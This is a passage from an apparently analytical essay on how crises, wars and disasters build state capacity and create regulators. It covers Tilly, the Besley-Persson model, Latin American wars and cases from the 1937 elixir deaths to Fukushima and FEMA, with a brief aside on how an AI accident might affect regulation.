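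These results also weaken another of Hetherington and Nelson's arguments, that rallies arise because the American constitution makes one person both head of the government and symbol of the nation. In Britain the monarch is the symbol. If the argument were right, prime ministers should gain little from a crisis, but several gained a lot in 2020. In late March more than 70% of Britons told the pollster YouGov that their government was handling the virus well, though by June fewer than half did. In the United States, where politicians were soon quarrelling over the pandemic, Donald Trump's approval in Gallup's polls rose only from 44% to 49%. One comparison proves little, but this one fits Brody's theory.

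### What leaders do with the extra support

Even a large rally in public support is short compared with the time it takes to pass a major law. The drug bill introduced in 1933 took five years to become law, while the rallies of 1962 and 1991 had mostly faded within eight months. A government that wants to make lasting changes therefore has to act quickly or find another source of support.

Congress moved fast after 11 September. Besides passing the PATRIOT Act, it created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks, and the agency still screens air passengers. The larger Department of Homeland Security came a year later, when trust in government had already fallen almost to its old level but Bush was still popular. Bush had drawn heavily on that popularity in the 2002 congressional elections, recruiting candidates, raising money and campaigning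 hard. His party gained seats in both houses, which no president's party had done in a first midterm since 1934. Hetherington and Nelson found no lasting rise in the number of Americans who called themselves Republicans, so the advantage belonged to Bush personally.

It is hard to tell how much the rally contributed to the new agencies, because Congress might have created them anyway after nearly 3,000 deaths. The response to Sputnik suggests that a president need not be popular for Congress to act. In 1958, when Dwight Eisenhower's approval fell to the lowest point of his presidency, Congress founded NASA and passed a law to fund scientific education because legislators of both parties feared the Soviet Union. Agreement about the threat seems to matter more than enthusiasm for the leader in building institutions.

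### War made the state

The sociologist Charles Tilly made the best-known argument that shared danger has lasting effects. He summed up European history in 1975 with the phrase "war made the state, and the state made war". A king who wanted to fight had to pay soldiers, so he needed officials who could find out what people owned and collect a share of it. Landowners and towns resisted, so the king either forced them or bargained, often by granting them courts or a say in taxation. When the war ended, many of the officials and their records remained, and the state could build on them in the next war.

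In 1985 Tilly compared the process to a protection racket, since rulers often charged their subjects for safety from dangers the rulers had created. But it did produce what Mann calls infrastructural power, such as the ability to collect income taxes. Besley and Persson point out in *The Origins of State Capacity* that Britain introduced an income tax in its budget of 1798 to pay for war with France, and the United States introduced one in 1861 during the Civil War. Sweden introduced a general income tax in 1861 and a progressive one in 1903, both times to pay for its armed forces. Sweden's case bears on the dispute between Cowen and Caplan about its large government, because it suggests that a country that keeps out of wars may still build up its tax system because it fears one.

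Europe is also a poor place to test Tilly's theory. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units there in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The survivors had strong states and had fought many wars, but many of the units that disappeared had fought many wars too. If war destroyed as many states as it strengthened, a historian who looked only at the survivors might not notice.

### A model of when rulers invest

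Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, treat state capacity as an investment that rulers make only if they expect to benefit. Their model has two periods and two groups of equal size, one of which holds power. In the first period the rulers can spend money on fiscal capacity, meaning the tax offices and records that set a ceiling on the tax rate a government can enforce. The higher ceiling is available only in the second period. By then a common threat may have appeared, and the other group may be in power. The rulers' choice satisfies this condition, with equality if they invest at all:

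w(π₂) × [E(λ₂) − 1] ≤ λ₁ × F′(τ₂ − τ₁)

The left side is the benefit of raising the ceiling slightly and the right side is the cost.

- τ₁ and τ₂ are the tax ceilings in the first and second periods, as shares of income.
- F is the cost of raising the ceiling, and F′ is the cost of the last small increase, which grows as the total increase does.
- w(π₂) is income per person in the second period. It depends on π₂, the legal capacity of the state, such as its courts and property registers.
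- λ₁ is what a unit of public money is worth to the rulers now.
- E(λ₂) is what they expect a unit of public money to be worth to them in the second period.

The rulers subtract 1 from E(λ₂) because their own group pays the tax too. If E(λ₂) is below 1, a stronger tax office would cost them more than they could hope to get back. In the simplest version of the model,

E(λ₂) = φα_H + 2(1 − φ)(1 − γ)

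Here φ is the probability of a common threat in the second period, α_H is the value of a unit spent on defence against it, and γ is the probability that the ruling group loses power. If the threat comes, any government spends its revenue on defence, which benefits both groups. If it doesn't, the group in power gives the money to its own members. Each group is half the population, so one unit of revenue per head provides two units for each member. The present ruling group gets those two units only if it is still in office, which has probability 1 − γ.

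In an invented example, income is 100, α_H is 3 and legal capacity stays fixed. Raising the tax ceiling by a fraction x costs 250x², so F′ is 500x and an increase of ten percentage points costs 2.5% of income. In peacetime λ₁ is 2, because the rulers could otherwise hand the money to their own group. With a 10% chance of a threat and a 40% chance of losing power, E(λ₂) is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 2, or 1.38. The rulers then raise the tax ceiling by 100 × 0.38 ÷ (2 × 500) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

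| | φ | γ | λ₁ | E(λ₂) | Rise in tax ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.38 | 3.8 |
| Rulers expect an external threat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.28 | 12.8 |
| Same, but war has already begun | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.28 | 8.5 |
| Rulers expect to lose power | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Rulers expect to lose power and a threat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.96 | 9.6 |
| Internal conflict, civil war unlikely | 0 | 0.26 | 2 | 1.48 | 4.8 |
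| Internal conflict, civil war likely | 0 | 0.44 | 2 | 1.12 | 1.2 |

An external threat more than triples investment in state capacity. But once war has begun, the army needs the money immediately, so the value of spending now (λ₁) rises to 3 and the rulers invest a third less in future capacity. The best time to build capacity is therefore when people expect a danger that has not yet arrived, because an emergency already under way may take the money the government would need.

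Rulers who expect to lose power don't strengthen the tax office in peacetime, since their opponents would probably use it against them. An external threat changes this, because even their opponents would spend the revenue on defending everyone. This is how the model explains Tilly's claim. The same reasoning applies to anything both sides value, such as a public health programme, and it would apply to control of a dangerous technology if both sides expected to want it.

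Internal conflict has the opposite effect. In the last two rows, the assumed chance that rulers lose power is 20% if they can repress their opponents and 50% if civil war breaks out. When the probability of civil war rises from 20% to 80%, the overall chance of losing power rises from 26% to 44%, and most of the investment disappears. Civil war also gives rulers less reason to improve the courts, because better courts raise wages, which the government has to match to recruit soldiers.

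A country can escape this problem without an enemy. In a fuller version of Besley and Persson's model, political institutions can force rulers to consider the opposition's interests. If rulers must weigh both groups equally, public money is worth at least 1 to them whoever wins the next election. For rulers who expect to lose power, E(λ₂) then rises from 0.66 to 1.2, and they invest. In *Pillars of Prosperity*, Persson (2011) calls a country weak if it has neither these institutions nor rule stable enough to make investment worthwhile.

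The data broadly fit the model. Besley and Persson report that countries that spent a larger share of the years from 1816 to 1975 in external wars have stronger tax systems and better protection of property today. Their earlier paper, *Wars and state capacity* (2008), found that correlations between conflict and taxation are largely consistent with external and civil war having opposite effects. These are only correlations, though, and strong states may have been more willing to fight. Besley and Persson also mention that fewer than 0.5% of country-years combine internal and external war, which they would expect if a common enemy stops people fighting each other. But both kinds of war are rare, so they would seldom coincide even if they were unrelated.

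*External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* points out that many countries that suffered external conflicts fell into factional politics, and sometimes civil war, instead of uniting. It therefore disputes the main assumption behind the idea that threats unite a country, which is that an external threat gives everyone the same interest. In the paper's theory, whether a greater risk of attack leads to more investment depends partly on the country's political institutions.

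The kind of threat matters as well. Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* that war encouraged rulers to build tax systems only after new military technology made money decisive on the battlefield. Before that, the threat of war held state-building back. Afterward, cohesive states invested in their tax systems, while divided ones dropped out of the competition. They find support for this in data on 374 battles. So even a common danger may leave a state no stronger if its rulers don't think building the relevant capacity would help them win.

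### Latin America: the wars that built states and the wars that broke them

Latin America long looked like a major exception to Tilly's argument that war builds states. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that the region's wars were too few and too limited to build strong states, and left deaths and debts instead. Governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties, which officials could collect at ports without knowing who owned land in the interior. Neighbours seldom destroyed one another, so a government could survive without building an effective tax system.

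Schenoni (2021), in *Bringing War Back in*, replies that this describes the twentieth century much better than the nineteenth. Between 1820 and 1914, Latin American countries fought eight international wars and European countries fought eleven. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average and killed 1.23% of the population, compared with six months and 0.29% in Europe. The war of 1864 to 1870 between Paraguay and an alliance of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay killed more soldiers than the Crimean War.

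Schenoni thinks researchers missed war's effect on the state because they grouped winners and losers together. Mobilising for war strengthens the central government everywhere. Victory then makes its new taxes and army legitimate, and politicians who opposed them look like traitors. Defeat discredits the people who built the state and brings their local rivals to power. Latin America is a good place to test this because the defeated countries survived, so researchers can follow them for decades.

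The test covers 18 countries from 1865 to 1913 and uses two measures of capacity, miles of railway and government revenue per person. Schenoni compares how these changed in countries that lost a war with how they changed elsewhere, after allowing for permanent differences between countries and for events that affected the whole region in a given year. Defeated countries ended up with 1,719 fewer miles of railway than they would otherwise have had, when the average network in 1900 was 2,025 miles. Schenoni reports that they also collected 70% less revenue per person, but the estimate actually implies 41% less. (The 70% is how much more an undefeated country would have collected.)

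After further adjustments for trade, urbanisation, army size and other factors, the losses shrink to 391 miles and about 17% of revenue. The most cautious estimate puts the drop in revenue at only 2% in a single year, but about 87% of each year's shortfall carries over into the next, so the drop would eventually reach around 16%.

The evidence rests on six wars and only six defeated Latin American countries. The comparison also assumes that luck largely decided the wars, since otherwise the losers might have fallen behind even without a defeat. Schenoni defends this assumption with historians' accounts of how close the key battles were, and shows that winners and losers were on similar paths before the wars. Railways are a more doubtful measure because the winners included Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, huge countries with a lot of track to lay. This may be why the railway estimate falls so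 sharply after the adjustments.

The histories of individual countries are more persuasive. Before its war, Paraguay had one of the strongest states in the region. The government owned 90% of the land, ran its own iron foundry and began the war with a larger army than its enemies combined. Afterwards it had 2,500 soldiers, whose pay took a fifth of the budget, and it sold off most of the public land. Both parties that emerged favoured a minimal state. Some of the state's decline came from the destruction itself, since a country that has lost a large part of its people cannot collect much tax, whatever the survivors think of the government.

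Peru is a better test of the argument about legitimacy. In the 1870s its government organised local elections, founded a training college for officials and carried out the first national census. When Chile declared war in 1879, Peru taxed incomes, property and sugar exports, which hurt the landowners. Then it lost two ironclad warships and the province of Tarapacá. By December the rebel leader Nicolás de Piérola had taken power. He soon began to undo the reforms, more than a year before Chilean troops occupied Lima. After the war the government left each of Peru's 18 departments to collect its own taxes.

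To estimate how much defeat harmed Peru and Paraguay, Schenoni compares each country with a weighted mix of others that resembled it before the war. Both fell behind their comparison mixes soon after losing. The result for Peruvian revenue is the least certain, because no mix could match Peru's earlier boom from selling guano as fertiliser.

Chile emerged from the same war with a stronger state. Its new state railway company laid 2,000 miles of track in six years, and when civil war broke out in 1891, neither side wanted to shrink the government. But Chile had also captured Peru's nitrate fields, and collecting revenue from nitrate exports takes few tax officials, so some of its gain was luck rather than skill.

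During the war against Paraguay, Argentines were much readier to support their state when it was winning than when it was losing, though the enemy was the same throughout. After Argentina and its allies lost the battle of Curupaití in 1866, provincial opponents of the central government rebelled and tied down half the Argentine army. In 1868 the allies won at the fortress of Humaitá, and the same year provincial leaders and supporters of central government accepted a common candidate for president.

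Centeno may still be right about the period after 1914. Schenoni agrees in *How War Made the State* that Latin America then became the world's most peaceful region, and suggests that this peace may explain why its states have developed so little since.

### When a threat builds capacity

A threat seems to strengthen a state when people see it as shared and think the state is coping. The first condition can hold without the second. Almost all Americans shared the humiliation of the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and Carter's approval rose at first, but it fell steeply as his efforts to free the hostages kept failing. A surge of public support gives a government time to show that it can cope, but does not make it able to. A government that fails may end up with less support than it started with, as some have after epidemics and financial crashes.

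An accident with a domestic technology may not meet the first condition. If an American company's AI system caused a disaster, the company, its customers and its critics would probably disagree about who was to blame and whether stricter control would help. Politicians could take sides within days, as they did over Covid-19. An attack by a foreign government using AI would be much more likely to unite people. Fear of falling behind China might also unite them, but they may then want faster development more than regulation. In Besley and Persson's terms, the country would invest in whatever both parties thought it needed to meet the threat, which might not include a regulator.

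## How disasters create regulators

Accidents unite a country less than foreign enemies do, but many regulators owe their existence or their main powers to an accident. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed the standard explanation in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, solutions and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists refine their proposals for years whether or not anyone wants them, while politics shifts with elections and the public mood. A disaster can force a neglected problem onto the agenda. If a solution is ready and politicians are willing to act, a policy window opens, a limited time in which a law can pass.

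Kingdon called such disasters focusing events, but he also applied the term to a politician's personal experiences. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest worse to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, argue that Covid-19 doesn't qualify, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one spread over months and across the world. It still dominated Congress's agenda, so a crisis can draw attention without being a focusing event under Birkland's definition.

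### From harm to law

A disaster leads to a law in roughly five steps. Something causes harm, people agree on the cause, somebody has a proposal to address it, a politician sponsors the proposal, and the legislature passes it. The proposal often predates the disaster, since few people can design a good agency in the weeks after one.

The process can stop at any step. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention, but each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, and the law seldom changes. Reform also becomes less likely as time passes, so people already promoting a proposal try to get a vote while the public is alarmed, and their opponents try to delay it until the discussion turns to what the proposal would cost.

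In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), Birkland calls his original theory "at best incomplete" because it implied that disasters teach people about the real problem. He now thinks a large disaster becomes a symbol that groups interpret to suit their aims. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create a policy by itself. Birkland also admits that nobody can tell how much attention an event will get until afterwards, so the theory is much better at explaining laws than at predicting them.

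### The elixir poisonings of 1937

The American drug law of 1906 rested on an optimistic view of enforcement. The chemist Harvey Wiley, often called its father, expected government chemists to find bad products and explain the violations to the makers, who would then correct them (Junod 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*). By the 1930s the law was obsolete. The FDA exhibited dangerous or useless products that were still legal, including a radium tonic that killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. Women's clubs campaigned for a new law, but the bill introduced in 1933 had still not passed four years later.

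In the summer of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths on 11 October. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining medicine, and with help from state and local officials they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Patients had already drunk most of the rest, and 105 people died.

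The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. It did not, so the company had mislabelled it. If the label had said "solution", the agency could not have forced anyone to return it. Commissioner Walter Campbell used this absurdity to argue for a new law. He also pointed out that other drugs were still killing or blinding people. One of them, dinitrophenol, had been on the market for years, but none of these injuries had persuaded Congress to act.

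In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call the usual explanation of laws passed after disasters the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event outrages the public and politicians respond. It competes with capture theory, which holds that regulation comes to serve the industry it covers. They complain that scholars repeat the tragedy narrative without examining how a crisis produces a statute. Carpenter's later history of the FDA credits the law that followed the 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths mainly to the agency and its allies in Congress, who shaped the public's understanding of the deaths. According to a review in Asterisk, newspapers at first gave the story limited coverage because most of the victims were African-American men. Congress acted after a report from the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, drew attention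 to the death of a young white girl. The review probably overstates how unusual she was, since 34 of the dead were children.

Carpenter's account explains why these deaths had more effect than earlier ones, but the deaths still mattered. The FDA had the same allies in 1936, and they could not get the bill passed. Passing it took both the poisonings and an agency that knew what to ask for. By late November 1937 the department was recommending that the government license new drugs. According to Asterisk, the FDA had wanted this power for some time, although licensing is not on the agency's own list of the reforms it sought before the disaster.

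Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA gained a clear right to inspect factories and the power to seek court orders. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, the agency had more trouble using its new powers against false claims, largely because patients kept coming forward to say that worthless remedies had cured them.

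In 1962 Congress strengthened the law again after the thalidomide disaster, which had mostly happened abroad. A reform bill was failing when staff of Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee told a Washington Post reporter about Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had refused to approve the drug. The story ran in July, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill by October. Reformers can apparently use another country's disaster if they make it feel close to home.

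### The Grand Canyon collision of 1956

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying outside the controlled airways, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft themselves. A controller in Salt Lake City knew that both expected to cross the same line at the same altitude and time, but he had no duty to warn them.

Several bodies shared responsibility for American airspace. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, part of the Commerce Department, directed air traffic. The separate Civil Aeronautics Board wrote safety rules and investigated crashes, and the armed forces managed many of their own flights. President Eisenhower already knew the system was struggling, and four months before the collision he had appointed Edward Curtis, an Eastman Kodak executive, to plan a better one.

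Curtis's report in May 1957 recommended a single independent agency. Congress initially created only a temporary board to modernise the equipment. In April 1958, an Air Force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people. A military jet hit another airliner over Maryland on 20 May, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the next day, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. The Federal Aviation Agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration) took over air traffic control and safety rules, with authority over civil and military use of the airspace. The Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents.

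The two smaller collisions got the bill moving, although people remember the Grand Canyon collision as the agency's origin. This fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which finds that a single event rarely opens a policy window and that governments respond more to accumulated experience. In 1949 a fighter struck an airliner near Washington's main airport, killing 55 people, including a member of Congress, but no major reform or new agency followed.

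### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation was released, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm as too small to measure.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the United States already had a specialist regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had begun work in 1975. It had also had a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote that other operators might make a dangerous mistake in the same situation, but the advice never reached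 Three Mile Island.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. The NRC then required better training, clearer control rooms and working emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every operating plant. In June 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. Kemeny's commission also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

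The power companies moved faster than Congress and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. The institute sends experienced engineers, including staff from rival companies, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how the others have done, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The companies had a strong reason to police one another because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. The institute gave the industry access to expertise that the government would have struggled to recruit. But it has no legal authority and the public can't check its grades, so it works best when backed by a regulator that can close a plant.

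The 1979 Three Mile Island accident mostly accelerated changes that were already under way, though it also led to a new inspection institute. AI Impacts notes that safety rules were tightening and that companies had cancelled many planned reactors before the accident.

### Fukushima, 2011

Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan had tightened its rules after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, and a government reorganisation in 2001 placed the new regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, in the ministry. In 2007 international reviewers asked Japan to clarify how the agency's role differed from that of a separate advisory commission. Little had changed by 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

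The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people. The reactor failures forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but probably caused far fewer deaths. AI Impacts cites a model that predicts 130 additional cancer deaths, which is likely too few to detect.

Almost everyone agreed that Japan should separate nuclear regulation from promotion, but the parties disagreed about how. The government proposed an agency under the environment ministry. The opposition Liberal Democratic Party, which had overseen the growth of nuclear power for decades, demanded a commission that ministers could not direct. The law parliament passed in June 2012 largely followed the opposition's plan, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September.

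The new authority could make existing plants meet current safety standards. Previously, older plants could keep running under the rules that applied when they opened. Precautions against severe accidents, until then largely voluntary, became compulsory. The law also restricted transfers of staff back to ministries that promoted nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the new standards and is good evidence that it was independent in practice.

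Other governments drew different lessons from the Fukushima accident. Germany decided to close all of its reactors, while the United States kept its own running under stricter requirements. Each country's existing politics influenced its decision at least as much as the accident did.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. American law controlled transfers of dangerous pathogens but not possession, so a laboratory that already held anthrax and never sent it anywhere did not have to register. Congress had ordered the transfer rules in 1996, after a white supremacist bought plague bacteria by mail order. The Justice Department had asked for controls on possession in 1999, but Congress did not pass them.

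Congress soon gave the government considerable authority over dangerous pathogens. In October 2001, the PATRIOT Act banned certain people from possessing them. A second law, in June 2002, required laboratories to register if they held any pathogen on an official list, and required the FBI to check everyone with access.

The federal government also paid for much more of the work it was trying to control. Spending on biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health rose from about $50 million in 2001 to roughly $1.5 billion in 2003. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, counted five laboratories at the highest safety level before the 2001 attacks and 15 by 2007, including at least one still in planning. At the next level down, the number of laboratories registered to handle listed pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The auditors found that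 no agency was responsible for tracking all of these laboratories or judging their combined risk.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, although an expert panel later said the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, the danger came from someone with legitimate access, and the government had responded to the attacks by giving many more people access. If the new checks halved the risk from each person but the number of people tripled, the total risk would rise by half, even though every laboratory was better regulated.

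### How long the laws took

| Event | Deaths | What was under way before | Main law | Months from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir poisonings, October 1937 | 105 | Drug bill in Congress since 1933 | June 1938 | 8 |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 128 | Presidential adviser planning new air traffic system | August 1958 | 26 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None known | Gradual tightening of safety rules | June 1980 | 15 |
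| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | 5 | Request in 1999 for controls on possession | June 2002 | 8 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Over 18,000, nearly all from the earthquake and tsunami | International reviewers' advice in 2007 | June 2012 | 15 |

The two laws that passed fastest had the most specific proposals behind them. Five cases can't establish a rule, especially since the anthrax letters arrived just after the attacks of 11 September, when Congress was passing security laws unusually fast. But Kingdon's theory would predict this pattern.

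The other three laws took longer than the rallies of 1962 and 1991 lasted, so something besides the first shock must have kept politicians interested. In aviation, it was further collisions. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission kept the accident in the news. In Japan, reactors shut down one after another for inspection and did not restart, until none was running in May 2012. The power companies were losing a great deal of money and needed a regulator that the public would trust to judge whether a plant was safe. An industry that normally resists regulation may come to want it if it can't sell its product otherwise.

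Organisations that already have money and authority can act much sooner. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a student, stopped about 10% of the early internet in less than a day. The incident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026). The Defense Department's research agency had the team running within weeks, without a new statute.

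Counting only the time until a law passes understates how long regulatory change takes. Japan's new safety standards took effect in July 2013, more than a year after the law passed. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, estimates that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to establish what went wrong and then to design and carry out a remedy.

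### How often disasters lead to reform

The five disasters in the table were chosen because they led to new powers, so they can't show how often disasters have that effect. A hypothetical country might have 200 serious accidents in 50 years and pass ten major safety laws, eight of them after an accident. A historian who studied only the laws would find that 80% followed an accident, but could miss that only 4% of the accidents led to a law.

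Nohrstedt and colleagues studied disasters in 85 countries and found no association between unusually bad years and better policy. They used a database of 10,976 natural hazard events since 1970, mostly to establish what was normal for each country. The database includes events that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help.

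The lack of association held whether the researchers calculated a country's normal toll over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years, and after they allowed for national income, starting scores and the type of hazard. However, countries with heavier economic losses made somewhat more progress on preparedness and on treating disaster risk as a priority, though this depended on which period they used as normal. Swaziland improved more than any other country even though hazards had affected fewer of its people than usual.

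The study's method is a good test of whether governments respond to a few bad years, but a poor test of whether they respond to a focusing event, a catastrophe that the whole country watches. Australia counted as badly hit because 21 people died in its floods and storms, almost three times its normal toll. Canada's 15 deaths were less than half its normal toll. Neither figure is likely to have changed national politics.

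Timing may also hide some reforms. If a country suffered a disaster in 2008 and improved its policy in 2009, the improvement would raise its baseline score, which covers 2007 to 2011, and shrink the measured change. The study also covered only national policy, although people often adapt locally.

Japan reported no change in disaster policy after 2011, yet its parliament replaced the nuclear regulator in 2012. The study's scores missed the main institutional reform because they covered preparations for natural hazards. This is a reason not to apply the study's result directly to industrial accidents, but it doesn't show that disasters generally produce reform.

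Nohrstedt and colleagues think their findings fit theories of institutional inertia, in which established beliefs and routines survive even severe shocks. They doubt that governments gradually learn to do better from repeated disasters. They also say their results do not show that rebuilding costs crowd out reform, another common explanation for inaction.

### What separates reform from inaction

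Even if most disasters change little, some lead to significant reform. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. The responses range from cosmetic gestures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised institutions. In a presentation on the project, Balleisen listed features that separate significant changes from cosmetic ones: earlier reforms that opponents had blocked, severe harm with clear victims and villains, a public that feels the same could happen to it, a persuasive story about the cause, and repeated crises.

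The cases here best support the explanation that disasters get blocked reforms passed. The drug bill and the controls on possessing pathogens had both been proposed before the disasters that got them through Congress. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 also ended a long deadlock, according to DeLeo and colleagues, and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Three Mile Island fits less well, because the most original reform was an industry body that nobody had been trying to get through Congress.

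Severity matters less than one might expect in whether a disaster leads to new controls. Five deaths from anthrax led to a new system of control, while 55 deaths in the air collision of 1949 did not. Covid-19, which may have escaped from a laboratory, killed millions, but AI Impacts reports that efforts to ban the riskiest virus research had produced no significant policy changes by 2023. The process stopped at the second step, agreement on the cause, because nobody had proved where the virus came from.

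A disaster may lead to strict regulation of a technology that did not cause it, since a persuasive story about the danger can matter more than an accurate one. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetically modified crops, but AI Impacts includes it among the events that activists used against them. People had learned to distrust what officials told them about food, and that distrust spread to this technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries. Supermarkets removed the products and several governments banned them.

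The evidence conflicts on whether repeated disasters lead to better policy. Successive aircraft collisions clearly helped create the Federal Aviation Agency, but Nohrstedt and colleagues found no sign that countries with more frequent disasters improved their policies more. Perhaps repetition helps only when the disasters are similar and suggest the same remedy. Three collisions all exposed gaps in air traffic control, whereas a flood, an earthquake and an epidemic might each require a different remedy.

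Balleisen's list is more useful as a set of hypotheses than as a forecast. The project mostly chose cases in which some reform followed, so it had few failures for comparison. Some of the features, such as a persuasive story, are also much easier to identify after a law has passed than to judge while several stories are still competing.

Governments also differ in what they change. In *Recalibrating Risk* (2014), another presentation on the project, Balleisen's co-investigator Jonathan Wiener lists changes of personnel, better monitoring, larger penalties, research funding and mergers of agencies among the possible responses. These affect different parts of state capacity. Larger penalties add legal authority but no expertise, while monitoring gives officials information they may not yet be able to act on. A government can also pass a new law without learning from the disaster. DeLeo and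 colleagues observe that many governments give more money to existing programmes without asking whether they work.

Balleisen raises the possibility of a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, like the US National Transportation Safety Board or the Dutch Safety Board. It would need the authority and money to find out what happened, and would keep checking whether its recommendations were followed. Such a body could help people agree on a cause while there is still a chance to change policy. Japan had to create its Fukushima inquiries after the accident, and the one its parliament commissioned reported on 5 July 2012, two weeks after parliament voted to create the new regulator.

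## Why new regulators often lack ability and lose ground

A law can create an agency immediately, but the agency then has to hire people who understand the industry, write rules, find out what firms are doing and win its first lawsuits. That can take a decade, and by then the public has usually lost interest. Official auditors tracked three American reorganisations and showed how slow this process is and how easily it goes wrong. The reorganisations followed the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

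### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

The Department of Homeland Security was created mainly to protect the country from terrorism, and opened in 2003 with 22 existing agencies and about 180,000 employees. One of the agencies was the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters and had been independent since 1979.

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. The House, the Senate, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inspector general and FEMA itself all reviewed the response. The Government Accountability Office testified in 2006 that every review had found problems in FEMA's leadership and capabilities. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) contains 38 recommendations.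 Fessler (2006), covering that report for NPR, highlighted fairly basic problems: poor communications, little coordination between agencies, and supplies that didn't arrive where and when people needed them.

The merger had weakened FEMA in some ways. The department moved grants for state disaster preparedness to another office, so FEMA had less contact with the local officials it would later have to work alongside. The House committee also reported that emergency managers had warned for years about the loss of experienced staff. In July 2005 the department announced that it would move preparedness work out of FEMA into a new directorate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (2006). Katrina came a month later, so that change can't explain much.

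FEMA had also failed as an independent agency, most notoriously after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The Coast Guard, which joined the Department of Homeland Security at the same time as FEMA, rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Congress had ordered the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions and capabilities intact, but had given FEMA no such protection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Coast Guard has its own boats, helicopters and career officers, while FEMA mostly coordinates the resources of other organizations. Still, it suggests that the merger further weakened an already weak agency, and that a merger need not ruin an agency that keeps its staff and functions.

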